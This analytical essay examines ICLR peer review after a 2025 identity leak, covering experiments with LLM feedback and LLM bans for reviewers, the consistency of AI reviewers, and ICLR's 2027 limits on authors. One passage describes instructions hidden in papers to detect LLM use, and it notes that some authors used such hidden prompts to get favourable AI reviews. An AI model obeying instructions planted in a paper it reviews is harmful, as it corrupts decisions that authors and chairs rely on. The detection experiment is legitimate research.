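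ICLR learned of the flaw in OpenReview at 10:09 a.m. Eastern time on 27 November 2025, and OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. By then someone had collected names and other details for more than 10,000 ICLR papers. ICLR learned at 12:09 p.m. that this dataset was circulating, and it had all the public copies it knew of taken down by 1 December. Early the next morning, its staff found that someone had posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers.

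Some of the harassment that followed came from outsiders, who also tried to bribe several reviewers. Reports suggested that people may have known about the flaw since 11 November, so any score changed during the discussion was suspect.

The chairs considered starting again with new reviewers but decided that the extra work would be unreasonable and would disrupt other conferences. They froze the reviews on the afternoon of the 27th and, by the end of the next day, had reset both the text and the scores and replaced the area chairs. The new area chairs, whose names outsiders did not know, could read the discussion up to that point and had until 6 January to write their recommendations. ICLR put them in groups of three to consult each other on difficult papers. It later banned community members who had taken part in collusion, threats or harassment, and desk-rejected their submissions.

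### Did acceptance still follow the reviewers?

The chairs said that acceptance followed reviewers' opinions much as before, but they published no figures to support this. Earlier data provide a baseline. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examined ICLR decisions from 2019 to 2025, focusing on papers near the score at which the chance of acceptance was 50%. Among these papers, the chance rose from about 12% for the lowest scores to 86% for the highest.

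If acceptance rose about as steeply with scores in 2026, the new area chairs, who had little time with unfamiliar papers, cannot have been deciding arbitrarily or ignoring the reviewers.

It does not show that the area chairs worked out where each discussion would have ended, which was their task. If two papers started with the same scores and reviewers raised only one paper's scores during discussion, the reset made their scores identical again. An area chair who followed the restored scores would have treated both papers the same, and the overall relationship between scores and acceptance could still have looked normal. The chairs also do not say which scores they used. Final scores in earlier years reflected the whole discussion, while the restored scores for 2026 reflect none of it.

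A better test may be possible, because someone saved a copy of the 2026 reviews on 21 November, six days before ICLR learned of the flaw. Researchers could take papers with the same starting scores and check whether those whose scores had risen by then were accepted more often. If they were, the new area chairs must have taken at least some of the discussion into account. But some of those increases may have come from the pressure on reviewers that led ICLR to reset the scores, which would weaken the test.

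## Experiments on reviewing and the new limits on authors

In response to its growth, ICLR ran an experiment for its Singapore meeting on getting better reviews from its existing reviewers. For 2027, it turned to reducing submissions.

### Private feedback for reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of five LLMs, built for ICLR 2025, that read a newly submitted review together with the paper and sent the reviewer suggestions. The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer, for example, had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the suggestions, and reviewers were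 free to ignore them.

The researchers randomly split the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would get feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. The system sent feedback on 18,946 reviews in the feedback group and skipped the rest, mostly because it found nothing to improve. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that got feedback, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, because the skipped reviews were better to begin with. If nobody revised the skipped reviews, the share for the whole feedback group was 22.4%, 13 percentage points above the control group.

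Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs. But the pairs all came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions they received, so 89% is a best-case figure.

Average score changes did not differ significantly between the groups. ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. This doesn't surprise me. The researchers designed the system to improve existing criticisms, not add new ones, and it rarely challenged a misunderstanding because it had to quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. It made reviews easier to answer, and authors' replies were 6% longer. The trial cost roughly $11,000 to run, or about 50 cents a review, so even a modest benefit may be worth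 the money.

### Banning LLMs or limiting them

The organisers of ICML 2026 tested two rules for reviewers. The first banned LLMs at every stage. The second let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 7,041 papers. The organisers randomly switched 1,686 of the other 16,877 papers to the ban.

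| | Switched to the ban | Limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score out of 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The differences in acceptance and scores are well within what chance could produce. Reviews were about 7% longer under limited use, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher, perhaps partly because they were longer.

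Dudík and ten colleagues also took 1,920 reviewers who would accept either rule, randomly assigned each to one of them, and compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. Average scores differed by 0.002 points. Reviews under limited use were about 5.5% longer, but area chairs rated them no better.

The trial compared two rules, and many reviewers broke theirs, so LLM use could still affect scores. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 165 of the 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. Among those allowed limited use, 36.5% admitted doing something their rule prohibited, such as having an LLM draft part of a review. Common reasons were too much work and doubt about what was allowed. The true shares are probably higher, because the survey excluded people whom ICML had already caught and other rule-breakers may have been less willing to answer.

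Pangram's software classed 48.2% of sampled reviews as human-written among people randomly assigned to the LLM ban, compared with 35.4% among those assigned to limited use. The choice of rule therefore changed AI use in only about one review in eight. By my arithmetic, a trial of this size could have missed an effect of LLM use on a reviewer's score of about half a point out of six, in either direction.

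The organisers also hid instructions in each paper under the ban, telling an LLM to include two particular phrases in its output. Some ICLR authors had used a similar trick to get favourable reviews. About 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews contained both phrases, and ICML desk-rejected 497 papers because of violations by 398 reviewers. This method is extremely unlikely to produce false accusations, but it detected only a small part of the LLM use that reviewers later admitted. Several survey respondents called it "already obsolete", since both reviewers and newer models could get around it.

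### How far to trust an AI reviewer's score

A reviewer who leaves the judgement to an LLM may get a different score each time they ask. A team led by Zongrui Yang, a doctoral candidate in computer science at the University of Auckland, had LLMs review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each under identical conditions. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for a little over 30%.

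The 56.5% is the share of papers on which the score did not drift, so the headline reverses the result. Requiring ten identical scores is also a demanding test. A model that gave every paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would produce ten identical scores for only about 57% of papers. Even the least steady model kept all ten scores within one point for 91.5% of the papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) used an easier test, comparing two reviews of the same paper by the same model. The ratings differed in 5% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and setting.

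Ratings vary much more between models than between repeated runs of the same model. In that study of 150 papers, Haiku rated 7% a weak accept or better, while Flash rated 96% that highly. A program chair could correct for a consistently generous model, but only after finding out which model each reviewer had used.

Human reviewers agree only weakly with one another. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined 36,464 active ICLR 2027 submissions with three public reviews. The correlation between one reviewer's score and the average of the other two was 0.20, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. On 99 of the papers, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.44, compared with 0.23 for a single human reviewer. The sample is small, and chance could just about explain the difference.

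In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews of journal articles with reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better by every measure they could construct. That may well be true of a single review, but a conference also relies on its reviewers to catch different problems from one another.

AI reviewers are much less independent of one another than human reviewers are. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, ran panels of up to eight LLMs on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. A single LLM agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did. But a panel of eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans, and the LLMs' errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. The panels also missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.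 Mueller tried six remedies, including a more varied choice of models, and none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. If all three reviewers of an ICLR paper leave their judgement to LLMs, the area chair may have far fewer than three independent opinions, even if each review looks good.

### AI help for reviewers and authors in 2027

Under ICLR's 2026 policy, reviewers could already lose their own submissions for making false claims in a review. For 2027, reviewers who use AI must disclose it, assess the paper themselves first, and keep logs.

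The first assessment seems to me the most useful of these, because a reviewer who has already formed a view can raise points the LLM missed. It is also the hardest to enforce, and ICML's experience suggests that many reviewers will skip it when they are short of time. Logs can be checked, but a reviewer who hides AI use will not submit one. Some ICML reviewers suggested that conferences provide their own vetted LLM and log its use, which would make honest use easier to monitor but would not stop anyone from using another LLM.

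In *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) offered authors free feedback from a system built on Google's Gemini models. Between 11 and 18 September, each author could have one paper checked for technical errors, weak experiments and unclear writing. The feedback went only to the authors, and ICLR kept it out of the review process. Google promised not to train its models on the papers and to delete them within seven days of the programme's end.

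Authors at earlier conferences liked the tool. At STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, 94% of participants found the feedback helpful. At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results ran new experiments because of it. The respondents chose both to use the tool and to fill in the survey, and nobody compared their papers with a control group. Still, an author who fixes a broken proof before submitting saves several reviewers from having to find the error.

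### The limits on authors

For 2027, the chairs also restricted how much people can submit and increased what they owe in return. ICLR's author guidelines set these rules:

- Nobody may be an author of more than 20 papers.
- Nobody may be an author of more than one no-reviewer submission, a paper on which no author is qualified to review.
- Anyone on three or more papers must review at least six.
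- Every other paper must have a qualified author who has registered to review at least three.

People with three or more papers must review, unless they are area chairs or other organisers. An author needs one accepted paper at any of 25 listed conferences and journals to qualify as a reviewer. Newcomers can therefore be on up to 20 papers if each paper has a qualified co-author, and the one-paper limit affects only groups in which nobody has published at those venues.

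ICLR said that during abstract submission it would flag authors who were over a limit. If they were still over the limit at the full-paper deadline, ICLR would desk-reject their excess papers at random.

Each author owes at most six reviews, a limit reached at three papers. Someone on 20 papers still owes only six, enough for two papers.

The main argument for the limits is the shortage of qualified reviewers. No-reviewer submissions made up about 20% of the total in 2026. ICLR's program chairs found that the conference desk-rejected a quarter of them and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. About 40% had authors who had submitted more than one such paper.

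These figures do not quite fit the official counts. A quarter of 20% of the 19,525 submissions is about 980 papers, but ICLR reports only 779 desk rejections in total. The chairs may have rounded heavily or included badly formatted papers that the official total leaves out.

If the figures are roughly right, reviewers wrote about 12,000 reviews for these papers, while their authors wrote none. But by my arithmetic, about 450 of the papers were accepted, or one in 12 of the papers in Rio, and the chairs call many of them excellent.

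### Objections to the limits

An established physicist or doctor who has published for decades, but never at any of the 25 venues, counts as new. So does a group at a university where nobody has published in machine learning. The chairs acknowledge the problem for established researchers from other fields, and for junior researchers with several good papers that careless reviewers rejected elsewhere. They reply that everyone can still submit one paper, and that fairer reviews will help first-time authors too. The 2026 data partly support them, since about 60% of no-reviewer submissions had no author with a second one. The limit hurts a minority, but some of those people have done nothing wrong.

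The one-paper limit also gives newcomers a reason to add a qualified researcher as an author even if that person did no work on the paper. The chairs call this "gift authorship", say they are watching for it, and ask people to report it. They also trust senior researchers to refuse. The 20-paper cap is partly meant to stop one person from doing this on a large scale, but it still lets someone join up to 20 papers in return for only six reviews a year.

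Others may think that 20 is far too high, and the chairs nearly agree, because they find it hard to imagine how anyone could contribute meaningfully to that many papers. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had more than 20 submissions for 2026, which would be around 120 people if ICLR had as many authors per paper as ICML. None of them had more than 20 accepted. The chairs chose a high number because a lower cap at short notice could have hurt students, who often cannot control which papers their supervisor joins.

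Random rejection creates the same problem for students. If a supervisor is on 21 papers, ICLR may reject a student's best work and keep a worse paper from the same group. The early warning lets the group choose for itself, but nobody can remove an author after the abstract deadline, so from then on the group can only withdraw a whole paper. One advantage of choosing at random rather than on merit is that nobody has to review the excess papers first.

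The chairs also tried persuasion in the call for papers. They asked first-time authors to keep working on their paper if they were not certain that everything in it was correct, and experienced authors to submit their "slow science" instead of more projects that AI tools now let them finish in half the time.

### Other ways to reduce the load

Area chairs could reject hopeless papers before anyone reviews them. This would spare reviewers the worst submissions without limiting anyone's output, but it would move the work to a smaller group. If 60,000 papers were divided among 1,634 area chairs, the number in 2026, each would have about 37 to look through, three times as many as in 2026. A quick look would catch placeholder results and invented references, but would be less reliable at catching a flawed experiment in a fluently written paper.

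AAAI reviews papers in two stages and gives a full set of reviews only to those that pass the first. If ICLR gave 60,000 papers two reviews each and then gave two more to the stronger half, it would need 180,000 reviews, compared with 240,000 if every paper received four.

The weakness of this approach is that reviewers agree so little. If the 0.20 correlation for 2027 is typical and reviewers are interchangeable, the average of two scores has a correlation of only about 0.5 with the verdict of a very large panel, compared with about 0.65 for four scores. So a first stage with two reviews would reject many papers that deserved further review. The worst papers may have been withdrawn before the researchers collected the scores, which would make agreement look lower than it was. King and Worthington report that AAAI also added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers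 for its 2026 meeting. At ICML, 53.9% of survey respondents supported trying something similar. Mueller's results suggest that one such review could be useful but an eighth would add very little.

The journal TMLR has also adopted quotas. I think quotas are the most defensible of these options for a conference that has run out of reviewers, because they take no reviewing time and anyone can predict how they will apply. But they are a poor way to select good research, and ICLR will still need better early screening.

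### What a near tripling under the limits shows

If the October figures are right, submissions roughly tripled even with the limits in place. Nobody knows how many papers ICLR would have received without them, so the increase does not show that the limits failed.

In 2026, papers whose authors had several no-reviewer submissions made up about 8% of the total, and the limit would have let some of those through. At that rate, 60,000 papers under the limits would mean at most about 65,000 without them. But AI tools have improved since then, and the chairs expected far more no-reviewer submissions for 2027. Someone who can produce one paper with an AI agent can probably produce ten, so the number without limits might have been much higher.

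The limits prevent newcomers from each submitting many papers without a qualified co-author, so that can't explain the growth. The extra papers that ICLR allowed must have come from more people, or from groups with at least one qualified author. Some of those qualified authors may have been listed without contributing substantially to the paper.

The number of papers that reached reviewers probably grew much less than the number submitted. ICLR 2027 had 36,464 active papers with three reviews, about twice the 18,746 papers that were not desk-rejected at ICLR 2026. Gusev's sample of 125,850 reviews for 2027 is 65% larger than the total for 2026. Both 2027 figures are minimums, since each may omit some papers or reviews. The gap could come from random rejections, other desk rejections, abandoned abstracts, early withdrawals or fewer reviews per paper.

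Once authors' names are public after the December decisions, researchers can count how many people submitted exactly 20 papers and look for qualified authors who appear on papers with people they had never worked with before. They won't be able to count the papers that the limits kept out, because OpenReview deletes anything that authors withdraw before the full-paper deadline. Only ICLR knows how many abstracts it flagged, but the chairs have promised to share data on how the limits worked.
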